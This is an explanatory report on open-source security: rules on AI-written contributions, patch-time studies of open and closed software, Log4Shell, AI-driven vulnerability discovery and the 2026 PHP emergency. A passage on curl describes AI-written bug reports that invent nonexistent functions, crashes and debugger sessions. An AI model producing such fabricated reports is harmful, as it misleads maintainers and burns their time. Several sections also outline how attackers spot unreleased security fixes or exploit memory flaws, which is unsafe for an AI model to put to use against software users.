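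But openness also let a stranger whom no employer had vetted take partial control of software that much of the internet depends on. The files containing the backdoor were public for about a month, and nobody found it by reading the code. If the backdoor had run a little faster, Freund might never have looked. The case is therefore weak evidence that many eyes find flaws, and better evidence for letting users investigate when something seems wrong.

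### Rules for people

The emails to Collin are a good reason to treat harassment of maintainers as a security problem. Many projects have a code of conduct, which sets out what behaviour is unacceptable, where to report it and who can warn or ban the person responsible. Moderators can't easily tell a fake user from an impatient one, but they can stop either from bullying a maintainer. This is harder for a lone maintainer, who has to moderate their own harassers, but a foundation that hosts the project can provide another moderator.

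Open communities also face more potential attackers than they used to. *How to keep Open Source open* (Quintessence), a talk at a hacker conference in December 2025, argues that attacking a community of developers once took knowledge and resources, but now "anyone with a grudge can make a bot army". Quintessence recommends "responsible friction", obstacles that protect a community without closing it. Every obstacle will also put off some honest newcomers, and a project as short of help as xz may need them. Other protections don't get in newcomers' way. In a major incident, for example, curl names one person to deal with the press so that the others can work on the fix.

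AI has created another problem of conduct, because a contributor can now produce in minutes a change that takes a maintainer hours to check. Yang, He and Zhou (2026), in *To Ban or not to Ban*, compared the rules on AI-written contributions in 67 well-known projects and communities. They found three approaches:

| Approach | Projects | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Allow AI under special conditions | 40 | llama.cpp, a program for running language models, requires contributors to disclose AI use |
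| Prohibit AI-written contributions | 14 | NetBSD, an operating system, presumes such code to be "tainted" |
| Apply the same quality rules to everything | 13 | Oh My Zsh, a command-line tool, declines to police which tools people use |

The projects that prohibit AI mostly worry about copyright, since nobody has settled who owns a model's output or whether it copies code under an incompatible licence. Careful review can't remove that risk. Projects that allow AI under special conditions care more about responsibility. CloudNativePG, a database project, tells contributors that "The AI generated it" is never an acceptable answer to a reviewer's question. The Linux kernel's *AI Coding Assistants* also aims to keep people responsible. It requires a tag on AI-assisted changes and forbids the AI to add the line that a person uses to vouch for the code.

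Of the 67 projects, 23 mixed these approaches. Yang and colleagues chose prominent projects with written rules, so their counts don't show how common each approach is in open source generally. They also didn't test whether the rules work. A ban depends largely on contributors' honesty, because reviewers often can't tell how someone wrote the code.

A ban on AI-written text can also hinder the disclosure of vulnerabilities. GNOME says the overwhelming majority of the vulnerability reports it receives now contain such text. It has therefore stopped forwarding reports to the trackers of member projects that prohibit it, and only tells their maintainers that a report exists. A project can avoid this by exempting vulnerability reports from its ban. That seems sensible, since a badly written report may still be correct.

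### When the project is an AI model

These procedures work for the code around an AI model, but less well for the model itself. If an open-weight model sometimes recommends a dangerous dose of a common medicine, a security team could reasonably reject a report of this because no line of code is wrong. The project needs a separate contact for harmful behaviour and people able to judge it, in this case somebody who knows about medicines.

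Confirming the report is also harder. The Linux kernel's developers don't accept a security bug they can't reproduce, which is reasonable for most software, but a model can answer the same question differently each time. If it gives the dangerous dose in 2% of its answers, a maintainer who asks 50 times has a 36% chance (0.98^50) of never seeing it. The maintainer would need about 150 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it at least once. A useful report therefore includes the exact version of the model, its settings, the full prompt and the number of attempts, as well as the worst answer.

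Developers of open models have to rely partly on documentation where ordinary software would get a patch, because retraining may take months. In the meantime, they can describe the problem in the model card, so that a company building a health app knows to test for it or add a filter. The warning should also reach people who use fine-tuned versions, which may have inherited the fault. This is only possible if those versions' model cards name the original model.

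Developers can sign a model's weights just as maintainers sign a release, so anyone who downloads a copy from another site can check that nobody has replaced or altered it. As with xz, though, a signature doesn't protect against a dishonest signer, and it doesn't show what the model learned in training. The closest equivalent to a reproducible release would be to retrain the model from public data and code. This is realistic for the smallest Olmicro model, but not for a large model whose developer keeps the data private. Even with the same data and code, tiny differences in the order in which chips add numbers can lead to different weights, so a correctly retrained model may not match the original exactly.

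## Do open projects fix security flaws faster than closed ones?

Suppose the imaginary photo library has another flaw. It first appears in the version released on 1 January 2020, a researcher reports it on 1 January 2024, and the maintainers release a fixed version ten days later. A hospital that uses the library installs the fixed version on 1 June. The maintainers were quick, but the flaw had existed for four years before the researcher reported it, and the hospital remained exposed for almost five months after the fix was available.

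To compare open and closed software, one has to keep at least four measures apart:

| Measure | What it covers | In the example | Who mostly controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time to discovery | From the first vulnerable release to the report | 1,461 days | Whoever is searching |
| Time to fix | From the report to the release of a fixed version | 10 days | Maintainers or the vendor |
| Time to installation | From that release until a user installs it | 142 days | Downstream users and the update system |
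| Number of attacks | How often attackers try to use the flaw | Unknown | Attackers |

None of the studies below covers all four, and the one most often quoted in favour of open source does not measure time.

### How many published flaws stayed unpatched?

In 2011 Schryen compared 17 widely used programs, choosing open and closed ones that did the same job. He took the list of flaws from the US government's National Vulnerability Database as it stood at the end of January 2009. He then searched vendors' websites and other public sources for patches until the end of February, which left time for companies that release patches on a fixed day of the month.

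In the median open program, 17.6% of the published flaws had no patch, compared with 30.4% in the median closed one. The individual programs differ much more than these medians suggest:

| Type of program | Closed | Unpatched | Open | Unpatched |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | Internet Explorer 7 | 66.2% | Firefox 2 | 20.4% |
| Email | Outlook Express 6 | 65.2% | Thunderbird 1 | 5.5% |
| Web server | IIS 5 | 48.2% | Apache 2 | 26.3% |
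| Office | Office 2003 | 4.0% | OpenOffice 2 | 21.1% |
| Operating system | Windows XP | 30.6% | Debian 3.1 | 14.5% |
| Database | Oracle 10g | 12.7% | MySQL 5 | 24.2% |

Microsoft left two thirds of the flaws in its browser unpatched but only 4% of those in Office. Apple, also a closed vendor, left 6.7% unpatched in Mac OS X. The share of flaws left unpatched varied more among closed programs, with a standard deviation of 24.7 percentage points, than among open ones, with 6.9. Schryen concludes that a vendor's policy, more than openness, determines how it patches, although open development seems to prevent "extremely bad" patching.

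That conclusion is more convincing than the two medians. Six of the nine closed programs came from Microsoft, and the closed median is the figure for Windows 2000, so the comparison is largely between open projects and one company in the 2000s. The published table also seems to contain an error. It lists 79 of Red Hat's 264 flaws as unpatched but gives the share as 14.77%, which would be 39 flaws. If 79 is right, the open median rises to 20.7%, still lower than the closed one.

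The raw shares also don't account for how serious each flaw was. Microsoft prioritized the worst flaws in Internet Explorer. On a scale from 0 to 10, the median severity was 9.3 for the flaws it patched and 5.0 for those it didn't. Schryen found no such pattern among the open projects. Internet Explorer users were therefore in less danger than the 66% figure suggests, though they were still at risk.

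Schryen did not calculate how long fixes took because the dates in the database were unreliable. A flaw that a vendor patched after three years therefore counts the same as one it patched the next day. Sridhar, Altinkemer and Rees compared patching speed in *Software Vulnerabilities* (2005), using several years of data on operating systems. They found that open-source projects were "only marginally quicker" to release patches.

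### Project Zero's deadlines

Project Zero is a Google team that looks for flaws in widely used software, including Google's own. It gives every vendor 90 days to release a fix before it publishes the flaw, and another 14 if the vendor promises to finish within that time. Because the team reports the flaws itself, it knows when vendors of both closed and open products learned of them, information Schryen lacked.

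In February 2022 the team's Ryan Schoen published figures for flaws that Project Zero had reported between 2019 and 2021 and that vendors had since fixed:

| Vendor or project | Fixed flaws | Average days to fix | Fixed within 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linux | 25 | 25 | 96% |
| Google | 56 | 44 | 95% |
| Mozilla | 10 | 46 | 90% |
| Adobe | 19 | 65 | 79% |
| Apple | 84 | 69 | 87% |
| Samsung | 10 | 72 | 80% |
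| Microsoft | 80 | 83 | 76% |
| Oracle | 7 | 109 | 43% |

Linux fixed security flaws in less than a third of the time Microsoft took. Mozilla, which also develops in the open, was faster than every closed vendor on the list except Google, whose products are a mix of open and closed. People understandably cite these numbers as evidence for openness.

Schoen is more cautious. The samples are small, so some of the differences may be due to chance. Mozilla's average covers only ten flaws, so one that took 150 days longer would raise it by 15 days. The team's researchers also choose their own targets, and a change in what they examine can look like a change in how vendors behave. Vendors may fix flaws faster for Project Zero than for an unknown researcher, because they trust its reports and know that it will publish. The averages also leave out flaws that nobody fixed. Of the 376 flaws reported,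 vendors declined to fix 14, and another 11 were still open.

Some rows also mix open and closed code. Google's products include the Chrome browser, whose code is mostly open, and Apple's include WebKit, the open-source engine of its Safari browser. Linux probably leads partly because its kernel developers can release a fix and leave distributors to package it, whereas Apple has to prepare an update for people's phones. As Ramsauer and colleagues found, Debian or Ubuntu could take months to include a kernel fix that was already public.

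Release schedules explain some of the remaining difference. Microsoft publishes most of its security updates on one Tuesday a month, and Schoen suspects this is why Microsoft is slow and so often needs the 14 extra days. A fix ready the day after that Tuesday has to wait about four weeks. An open project with a monthly schedule would have the same problem, and a closed company could abandon its schedule without publishing any code.

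The apparent advantage of openness disappears in one comparison of similar products, iOS and Android. Apple took an average of 70 days to fix 76 flaws in iOS, which is mostly closed. Flaws in Android, which is built on open-source code, took an average of 72 days to fix on both Samsung's phones and Google's Pixel phones. This is not a perfect match either, because there were only 16 Android flaws and the iOS figure includes apps such as iMessage that Apple updates together with the system. But if openness by itself made vendors much faster, one would expect the Android flaws to have been fixed at least somewhat sooner.

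### The patch gap

Project Zero could split the time to fix into two parts only for browsers with open code, where anyone can see the date on which a repair enters the public repository:

| Browser or engine | Flaws | Report to public fix | Public fix to release | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome | 40 | 5.3 days | 24.6 days | 29.9 days |
| Firefox | 8 | 16.6 days | 21.1 days | 37.8 days |
| WebKit | 27 | 11.6 days | 61.1 days | 72.7 days |

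All three have open code, yet WebKit, the slowest, took more than twice as long as the fastest. WebKit's developers published their fixes sooner than Firefox's did, but Apple then took two months to release them.

The second column of times covers most of the patch gap, the time between a fix becoming public and users installing the new version. When a closed vendor takes 73 days to release a fix, outsiders normally see nothing until the update comes out. In WebKit, the fix is public for 61 of those 73 days, so attackers can study it before users can get it. Two products that take equally long to fix flaws can therefore expose their users to different levels of risk.

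An attacker still has to notice which of the many changes to a program are security fixes. *How Open Should Open Source Be?* (Barth, Li and colleagues, 2011) tested how hard that is, using Firefox 3. Over about a year of development, its programmers made 14,416 ordinary changes and 125 that repaired vulnerabilities. They averaged almost 39 changes a day, but only about one security fix every three days.

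The simplest attack required no knowledge of the code. Mozilla kept its reports of security bugs private, but descriptions of code changes often included the number of the bug being fixed. An attacker could look up each number, and if the bug tracker denied access, the change was probably a security fix. This method would have revealed a security fix on 260 of 300 days.

Mozilla had begun to disguise the descriptions after attackers used this trick. Barth and colleagues therefore assumed that the descriptions revealed nothing and trained a standard machine-learning program on other information, such as who wrote a change, which files it touched, how large it was and when it arrived. The author's name is useful because only a few developers are allowed to see security bugs. The program ranked each day's changes by how likely they were to repair a vulnerability, and the attacker read the top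 two.

Barth and colleagues measured the harm by counting the days on which an attacker would know of at least one unreleased fix. An attacker who finds a fix 20 days before the next update gains 20 days, and finding a second fix in that period adds none. Over 229 days, an attacker using the ranking would have gained an extra 148 days. Even an attacker who read two random changes a day would have gained more than two months.

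These figures could overstate the harm, because the study did not test whether someone who understood a repair could build a working attack from it. They could also understate it, because the program used only a few clues and its default settings, which a skilled attacker could improve on. Barth and colleagues advised projects to keep security fixes in a private branch until the day of release. According to Schoen, Firefox's developers now deliberately delay publishing such fixes, which helps explain why they seem slower than Chrome's in the first column of times. A project could improve its times in that column by publishing every repair immediately, but this would make its users less safe. Keeping repairs private, however, means fewer people can check them, so the better remedy is to release the new version soon after the fix.

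### Flaws that last for years

Studies of package ecosystems, the large public collections from which programmers download ready-made components, seem to show much slower fixes. *Chasing the Clock* (Rabbi, Champa and colleagues, 2025) found average "fix times" of 1,433 days for critical flaws and 1,662 days for minor ones in Maven, the main collection for the Java programming language. By these figures, Maven's maintainers would appear to be more than fifty times slower than the Linux developers.

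The difference comes mostly from how fix time is defined. Rabbi and colleagues count from the release of the first vulnerable version rather than from the report of the flaw. By this method, the photo library's ten-day repair would have a fix time of 1,471 days, close to the Maven average. This measure is better described as the lifespan of a flaw, and most of that lifespan may pass before anybody knows the flaw exists. Earlier research that they summarise supports this reading, as people often took more than three years just to find a flaw in the Python collection PyPI.

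Libraries with more frequent releases removed their flaws somewhat sooner (a correlation of −0.25). Libraries that more programs relied on took slightly longer (a correlation of 0.13), although Rabbi and colleagues state the opposite in their conclusion. The second correlation is weak, but it goes against the belief that having many users leads to quick repairs. Other libraries had never fixed their flaws. Of these, 75 had critical flaws, which had existed for an average of more than ten years.

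Akhavani, Ousat and Kharraz (2025), in *Open Source, Open Threats?*, studied 31,267 vulnerability reports from more collections. The average lifespan of a vulnerability ranged from 847 days in Crates, the collection for the Rust language, to 1,473 days in RubyGems. Across all the collections, the average grew from 1,056 to 1,956 days over the study period, which began in 2017. They take this as a sign that security may be getting worse.

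Longer flaw lifespans could be a sign of worse security, but they may also reflect a collection's age, since a flaw can't be older than the package that contains it. RubyGems is about ten years older than Crates, which may account for much of the difference between them. Better searching can also raise the average, because finding and removing an old flaw adds a long lifespan to the data. A collection in which nobody looked for old flaws would have a shorter average lifespan but be less safe.

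Akhavani and colleagues also wanted to measure the time to fix, but many reports had no exact disclosure date. When there was a date, the fixed version had often come out before it. This should happen when a project follows coordinated disclosure, but it makes the time to fix meaningless when counted from disclosure.

Other researchers have measured repair times in open projects more directly, with varying results. *The Secret Life of CVEs* (2025) gives a median of 34 days from the report of a flaw to a patch in the source code. *Detecting Protracted Vulnerabilities in Open Source Projects* (2026) cites an average of 11 days for 369 flaws in npm, the main collection for JavaScript. In *Talos* (2017), Huang, D'Angelo and colleagues found an average of 52 days for five popular programs, ranging from 9 days for the file server ProFTPD to 73 for the web cache Squid.

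Repair times vary widely, which an average can hide. In the data from Huang and colleagues, developers patched 43% of the flaws within a week, but another third took more than 30 days. Some repairs were difficult. For 9 of the 21 flaws with detailed records, developers needed two to six attempts, and for one flaw in ProFTPD, the last attempt came 96 days after the first.

These figures are not comparable with Microsoft's 83 days. They cover different kinds of flaws, are measured from different starting events, and in some cases end when a patch enters the code instead of when a new version comes out. None of these studies from 2017 to 2026 measures repair times in closed products, so they show how much open projects differ from each other but add nothing to Schryen's and Project Zero's comparisons of open and closed software.

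Discovery times are even harder to compare. *Familiarity Breeds Contempt* (Clark, Frei and colleagues, 2010) used up to a decade of data on open and closed products to examine how long after a release the first vulnerability became public. Factors outside the software affected this time much more than the software's own properties. In Schryen's data, a new flaw became public every 40.6 days on average in the open web server Apache and every 40.9 days in its closed rival, Microsoft's IIS. This similarity is roughly what Anderson's equivalence argument would predict, but it comes from a single pair. Schryen warns against using such intervals to rank the security of programs, since they also depend on a program's size and on how many people are looking for flaws.

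### Fixed but not installed

Log4Shell is the best-known case of a flaw that was fixed quickly but still left many people exposed. The flaw was in Log4j, an open-source component that Java programs use to record events. When Log4j recorded a certain kind of text, it treated it as an instruction to fetch code from another computer and run it. An attacker could take over a server by typing that text into any field the server recorded, such as a username.

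A security researcher at Alibaba reported the flaw privately on 24 November 2021. The maintainers released a fixed version on 10 December, one day after details of the attack became public. The sixteen days from report to release were fewer than almost every average in Project Zero's table. The first fix was incomplete, and a better one followed three days later.

Installing the fix was much harder. Log4j is usually part of another product, sometimes inside a component of another component, so many companies did not know they had it. A company that bought a closed product containing Log4j had to wait for the vendor to replace the faulty part. In July 2022 a US government review board expected vulnerable copies to remain in use for years, perhaps a decade or longer.

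When a first fix is incomplete, users who have already updated must update again. This is not rare. Qi, Li and Wang (2026), in *Why Not Fix It Once and for All?*, collected 1,646 records of flaws that needed more than one patch. A study that measures only the time to the first patch will count such flaws as fixed too early.

Downstream developers are sometimes slow to fix a flaw because nobody has told them about it. *A Quantitative Study of Security Bug Fixes of GitHub Repositories* (Nakano, Yin and colleagues, 2020) examined 250 bug reports that mentioned a CVE number. In 120 of them, developers had responded by updating a component or changing their own code. In 44% of these cases, it took longer for someone to report the published flaw to the project than for the developers to fix it after the report. Developers often acted quickly once they knew, and one project updated the encryption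 library OpenSSL within a day of the new version's release.

Others were much slower. In September 2014, researchers disclosed a serious flaw in bash, a program that runs typed commands on most Linux machines. In February 2015, more than four months later, the software company Docker was still distributing an official image (a ready-made package of software) that contained the vulnerable version of bash.

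Surveys from security companies suggest that missed updates remain common. Security Today's *Unapplied Patches Drive Majority of Open Source Breaches* (2026) reports on a TuxCare survey in which 47.8% of organisations had suffered at least one incident involving open-source software in the past year. Of these, 61.4% said a patch had been available at the time. TuxCare sells patching services, so it has a reason to emphasise this result, and respondents described their own incidents from memory. But if the figure is roughly right, faster repairs by maintainers would not have helped most of the affected organisations.

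The number of known flaws in finished products is also growing. According to Help Net Security's *Open-source security debt grows across commercial software* (2026), the company Black Duck found an average of 581 known vulnerabilities in each commercial codebase it audited, up from 280 a year earlier. A few codebases with tens of thousands of findings raise that average, but the median rose too. Nearly all of the codebases contained open-source components, which makes it hard to tell whether the open project or the closed vendor is responsible for a delay. If a closed product contains an old version of an open library, the open project may have fixed the flaw years ago in an update the vendor has yet to install.

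Automatic updates can greatly shorten the delay. Barth and colleagues estimated that the first 80% of Firefox users to update took an average of 3.4 days. Firefox and Log4j are both open source, but Firefox can update itself on a user's computer, while Log4j's maintainers had no way to update the products that contained it. A closed browser can also update itself, and a company that sells a closed component to other manufacturers may likewise be unable to update their products.

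### Are open programs attacked more often?

A project could repair its flaws quickly and still attract more attacks. LinuxInsider's *FOSS* describes a study that Sam Ransbotham of Boston College presented in June 2010. Ransbotham analysed two years of alerts from intrusion detection systems, which watch a network for signs of known attacks. The 400 million alerts came from 960 clients of the security company SecureWorks. Ransbotham linked them to published flaws and classified the affected software by hand as open or closed.

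Attackers began to use flaws in open-source software about three days sooner than flaws in closed-source software, and the attacks spread about 50% more widely. In *Does Open Source Code Increase Risk of Attacks based on Software Vulnerabilities?*, Ransbotham suggests that readable code is an advantage before a release, when many people can find flaws in it, but a disadvantage afterwards, when attackers can use it to learn exactly how a known flaw works.

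Ransbotham did not conclude that open-source software was less secure. Xakep (2010) reports that open projects may catch more of their flaws before release, which leaves fewer for attackers. A program with two flaws that attackers exploit quickly can be safer than one with twenty that they exploit slowly. Xakep also reports that flaws in open and closed software may not be equally important.

The security specialist Dave Aitel (2010), in *Open Source Not Exploited More Often*, thought better analysis would reverse even the narrower result. He objected that a single widely attacked flaw in WordPress, the open-source program behind many websites, could skew the whole study. He also objected that Microsoft releases repairs together. Suppose Microsoft repairs ten flaws in one update. Attackers need to exploit only one of them to break into every computer without the update, so the other nine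 appear never to have been attacked. An open project that repairs ten flaws on ten different days gives attackers a reason to look at each. The open flaws then seem more dangerous, although the users of both programs may suffer the same number of break-ins.

Aitel also pointed out that the study ignored zero-days, flaws that attackers use before the developer knows about them. A later analysis by the security company Recorded Future included them. According to eWeek's *Network Defenders Have About a Week to Patch Flaw, Study Finds*, attackers had been using zero-days in open-source software for more than 52 days on average before anyone disclosed them, compared with about 25 days for proprietary software. After disclosure, the two kinds of software differed little.

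The two results are hard to reconcile because Ransbotham found that open source was at a disadvantage in attacks on published flaws, where Recorded Future found almost no disadvantage. The zero-day figures are evidence against the idea that many readers will notice a problem quickly, but they include only attacks that somebody eventually discovered. They would leave out a flaw in a closed program that attackers used for years without anyone finding out. Both analyses provide some evidence about the risk to users, but neither measures whether open or closed projects repair flaws faster.

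### What closed vendors don't reveal

All the comparisons share a difficulty, because most of what researchers know about closed software comes from its vendors. A company can find a flaw in its own product, fix it in the next update and never mention it. The flaw then has no CVE number and is missing from Schryen's data and any other study based on public records. The industry analyst Jay Lyman made this point about Ransbotham's study, asking how many flaws in proprietary code people had discovered but not reported.

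Unreliable publication dates are as much of a problem as missing flaws. The National Vulnerability Database listed no flaws in Oracle's 10g database for the first 202 days after its release, then listed ten on a single day. Schryen thinks people had probably found them much earlier and that Oracle or the organisations behind the vulnerability database delayed publication. If so, a study that counted Oracle's time to fix from that day could underestimate it by months.

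Open projects have better records than closed ones, but researchers tend to study the open projects with the best records. Huang and colleagues chose popular, mature and actively maintained programs because they needed disclosure dates and the source code of each patch. They had to leave out closed software for the same reason, though they expected their conclusions to apply to it too. Such a sample is unlikely to include an abandoned library. Even if it did, flaws that are never fixed have no repair time to count, so they would not raise the average.

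Project Zero's method avoids several of these problems, since the same people report flaws to open and closed developers under the same deadline and record the dates themselves. A stronger version would cover many more flaws, compare products that do the same job, and count the flaws that nobody fixed. Bug bounty companies, which pass researchers' reports to both kinds of developer, may already have the dates needed. Schoen also asked vendors to publish their own totals. Installation would still be the hardest part to compare, because a company whose product updates itself can count how many customers have the fix, but the maintainers of a library like Log4j usually don't know who is running it.

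## What happens when AI finds flaws faster than maintainers can fix them?

Most studies of repair times date from when finding a flaw took a lot of skilled human work, which limited how many reports a project received. In 2026, AI models removed much of that limit. Stenberg quotes an example from the company Contrast Security, in which an AI scan of a business program with 1.8 million lines of code cost $315 and produced 3,560 findings. Checking them at half an hour each would take $128,000 of security engineers' time, about 400 times the cost of the scan.

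Finding flaws faster adds work at every later stage. *Private vulnerability reporting is reshaping open source security on GitHub* (Evans, 2026) reports that researchers are using GitHub's private reporting channel at a record scale. GitHub also reviews security advisories and requests for CVE numbers. *Security and Vendor response* (Saini, 2026) reports that GitHub made more than 6,000 advisory decisions a month between March and May, and still received more than it could review. Maintainers have to check each report, then write and release a fix. Meanwhile, attackers can use similar models to find the same flaw or work it out from the fix.

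### Anthropic's ledger

Anthropic publishes a running record of the flaws its models find in open-source software. In April 2026 it launched Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic had not released the model publicly because it considered it too easy to misuse. It also used the model to scan more than 1,000 open-source projects.

Anthropic sends some findings first to one of six outside security firms, which reproduces the flaw, judges its severity and writes a report for the maintainers. It sends others directly to maintainers, sometimes at their request. A public ledger lists each finding as a hash, which hides the flaw but lets anyone check later that Anthropic hasn't changed the details. In this ledger, "disclosed" means reported privately to maintainers (Coopersmith, 2026, *Anthropic's coordinated vulnerability disclosure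 dashboard*).

Coopersmith quotes the totals for May, and Anthropic (2026) gives those for November:

| | 22 May | 2 November | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flaws reported | 1,596 | 5,087 | 3,491 |
| Projects that received reports | 281 | 680 | 399 |
| Flaws known to have a patch | 97 | 629 | 532 |
| Share with a known patch | 6.1% | 12.4% | |
| Flaws without a known patch | 1,499 | 4,458 | 2,959 |

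The share of patched flaws doubled, but the number without a known patch almost tripled. Over these 164 days, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and learned of about three patches a day.

By November, maintainers had acknowledged 3,635 of the 5,087 reports, but only 629 had a known patch. A missing patch therefore doesn't necessarily mean that maintainers ignored the report. Many reports were also recent, and maintainers normally get 90 days before publication. But recent reports can't explain the whole gap between reports and patches. The reports in the May total were all more than five months old by November, and even if all 629 patches were for flaws in that group, only 39% of the group would have had a patch.

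Some repairs are also missing from the count, because maintainers can fix a flaw without announcing it, and Anthropic then has to find the repair by scanning the code with Claude. False reports probably affect the count less. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the 5,087 findings without an outside check, but the security firms confirmed 94.2% of those they did review. If the unchecked findings are valid at the same rate, removing the false ones raises the share with a patch only to about 12.8%. However, the findings that the firms counted as valid include duplicates of earlier reports and flaws that maintainers don't intend to fix, for example because attackers can't normally reach the code.

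Maintainers also seem to repair the worst flaws first. According to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), they had patched 75 of an estimated 530 high- or critical-severity flaws by 22 May, or 14%. They had patched 22 of the other 1,066 flaws, or 2%.

There is no matching figure for closed vendors. Anthropic's Glasswing partners found more than ten thousand serious flaws in their own software, but Anthropic doesn't say how many they fixed. It reports that companies using its Claude Security tool patched more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, but not how many they found, so nobody can calculate a fix rate. Anthropic attributes the speed to companies repairing their own code, while open-source fixes usually depend on volunteers. Mozilla, whose browser is open source, found and fixed 271 vulnerabilities in Firefox 150 while testing Mythos Preview. This suggests that paid staff and direct access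 to the model may matter more than whether the code is open.

The Next Web's *AI is finding twice as many software flaws. Almost none get exploited* (2026) reports that VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities and attacks, complained in July that the ledger had not grown beyond its original 1,611 entries. More than 150 findings had also passed Anthropic's own deadline for publishing them, with no update. The ledger had grown to 7,349 entries by November, but a record that its owner left unchanged for months is a poor basis for judging how quickly other people respond.

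Some maintainers have asked Anthropic to report more slowly because they need more time to design patches. A serious flaw found by Mythos Preview takes an average of two weeks to patch. Anthropic can't keep up with its own findings either. By November the outside firms had confirmed 6,009 flaws, but maintainers had received only 1,862 reports through this route. Some of the rest were duplicates, and Anthropic attributes many of the others to limited capacity. Slower reporting gives maintainers time to work carefully, but it also leaves more flaws unfixed that someone else's model could find.

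### False reports, then accurate ones

The curl project received many AI-written reports, both good and bad. It used to pay a bounty for vulnerabilities, and people began submitting AI-written reports that nobody had checked. One example in Stenberg's slides described a faulty function that did not exist, a crash that did not happen, and an invented debugger session. Maintainers had to reply "This isn't real" many times a day, which Stenberg blames for burnout.

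curl ended its bounty on 1 February 2026. The reports soon returned in large numbers, but most of them were now technically correct, and the share of invented ones stayed low. Ending the bounty may have discouraged people who were only after the money. AI models were also improving at the time, so it's hard to tell how much of the change came from removing the bounty.

Maintainers can reject a report about a nonexistent function fairly quickly, but a more plausible report takes hours or even days to assess. Stenberg considers AI great at finding bugs but still weak at understanding security, so many reports describe a real bug that no attacker could use. Several people often run the same tools and report the same bug. The reports rarely include a fix, although the tools can write one.

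Curl's team usually fixes a flaw quickly once it has confirmed it, whereas serious flaws found by Mythos Preview take two weeks to fix on average. Curl would therefore benefit most from better checking before a report arrives. Stenberg also finds that new discoveries in curl tend to be less serious. If maintainers can get through the reports, the software should gradually have fewer dangerous flaws left.

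### Checking before reporting

GitHub and its owner, Microsoft, tried checking AI findings themselves instead of leaving that work to maintainers. In a pilot called Codename MDASH, they reduced thousands of findings to 99 private reports for six open-source projects (Wolf and Cochran, 2026, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*). A Microsoft model did the first scan, GitHub's security researchers removed duplicates, and seven Microsoft researchers then confirmed each remaining problem by hand and proposed a repair. The Microsoft researchers spent about two days on each project, according to the Taiwanese outlet 商傳媒 (2026, *開源維護者苦於抓漏 微軟攜手 GitHub 推修復建議試驗*).

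The projects included ImageMagick, an image-processing program, and Netty, a networking library. One ImageMagick maintainer said just reading and understanding a security report used to take 30 to 60 minutes, and the checked reports made the work much more efficient. A Netty maintainer said the difficulty was now fixing flaws rather than finding them, and that fixing them depended entirely on maintainers' limited time.

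By 15 November, maintainers had fixed 55 of the pilot's 99 reported flaws, but only 14 of those fixes had reached a released version. Anthropic counts a flaw as patched only after the maintainers have released the fix, so the pilot's comparable share is 14%, against 12.4% in Anthropic's ledger. The pilot's share may well rise as the projects publish new versions. But the six projects all came from a GitHub funding programme for security, so they may have been better prepared than most.

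Two days per project is a modest amount of time for software this widely used. Spending two days on each of the 680 projects in Anthropic's ledger would take the team 1,360 days, and new findings would arrive before it finished.

### The PHP emergency

PHP is an open-source programming language that, by some estimates, more than 70% of websites use. On 21 October 2026, its developers released fixes for two flaws that could let a stranger take control of a server, and operators of a large part of the web had to update their software at once. Companies and governments took hundreds of sites offline that day, according to Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*.

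The more serious flaw involved PHP's limit on how much memory it may use to answer a visitor's request. If a request reached that limit while PHP was setting up its internal data, PHP stopped partway through. Its clean-up code then treated the half-finished data as complete, which corrupted the memory. An attacker could use this to run their own commands. In one common setup, the attack worked with default settings and before any of the website's own code had run, so even a carefully written website was vulnerable. The second flaw let PHP keep using memory from an earlier request after releasing it.

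One of PHP's developers had noticed signs of the first flaw two years earlier, in 2024, while fixing a problem from an outside audit, according to The PHP Foundation's *Today's PHP Security Release, and How We're Strengthening PHP Security* (2026). The Foundation is a nonprofit that funds much of the developers' work. Nobody knew a practical way to attack the flaw. The security team developed several possible fixes, but each had a drawback, such as breaking existing programs or requiring changes to many extensions written by other people. The team made decisions by consensus and couldn't agree, so the work stopped and restarted for months. The Foundation calls the delay "a structural failure", though Greig's claim that officials took no action is too harsh.

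The flaw became urgent in August 2026. The security firm Calif was auditing PHP as part of Patch the Planet, an OpenAI programme that helps open-source projects find and repair flaws. On 11 August one of its researchers reported a working attack, and OpenAI independently reported the same cause that day. The security company Wiz used AI models to find a way to exploit the flaw on 19 August, and within two days confirmed attacks on Drupal and WordPress, two of the best-known programs for running websites. It reported its findings on 24 August.

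The Foundation and Wiz describe the next few weeks differently. The Foundation says fixing the flaw was its security staff's top priority from 11 August. In Wiz's timeline, which Willison (2026) reproduces, PHP did not acknowledge Wiz's report or begin developing a coordinated fix until 21 September. Both could be partly right if the staff were already working on the problem but were slow to answer Wiz. They released the fix 71 days after Calif's report, within the usual 90-day deadline but about two years after the first signs.

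The flaws stayed secret until 20 October, two days before the planned release. Their CVE numbers began to circulate online that afternoon, and Calif mistakenly published a video of its attack. Tom's Hardware's *Devastated forum user who accidentally broke the PHP news embargo comes clean* reports that the forum user behind the leak hadn't known about the restrictions. PHP's developers brought the release forward by a day, but they couldn't publish immediately because they were still packaging the fix.

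Early the next morning, Chainguard, a company that sells secured copies of open-source software, published versions containing the fix before the agreed time. Like other distributors, it had received the fix in advance. The Foundation complained that attackers could now study the fix while everybody else waited for it. Chainguard's chief executive, Dan Lorenc, replied that reports of attacks justified the early release. Barnes (2026) argues in *Chainguard Broke the php2shell Embargo* that those reports are unconvincing.

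The Foundation examined several attack programs circulating on the evening of 20 October and found none that worked. But according to InfoQ's *PHP Patches Two Critical RCE Flaws That Were Already Under Attack* (2026), Amazon recorded an attempted attack four days before the patches came out. If that attempt used one of these flaws, somebody outside the group knew about the flaw before the leak. That would be a good reason to release the fix early for everyone, but a weaker reason for a single company to release it early on its own.

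PHP's developers handled the release fairly well. They gave Linux distributors the patches in advance and published settings that reduced the danger for people who couldn't update. They also offered source-code fixes for three old versions they no longer support, in the news archive headed *PHP 8.6.0 RC5 available for testing* (2026). Many servers probably still went unpatched. Greig cites a count of at least 758,000 internet addresses with unsupported versions of PHP, and an estimate by the security group Cisco Talos that about half of the vulnerable systems might never receive a patch.

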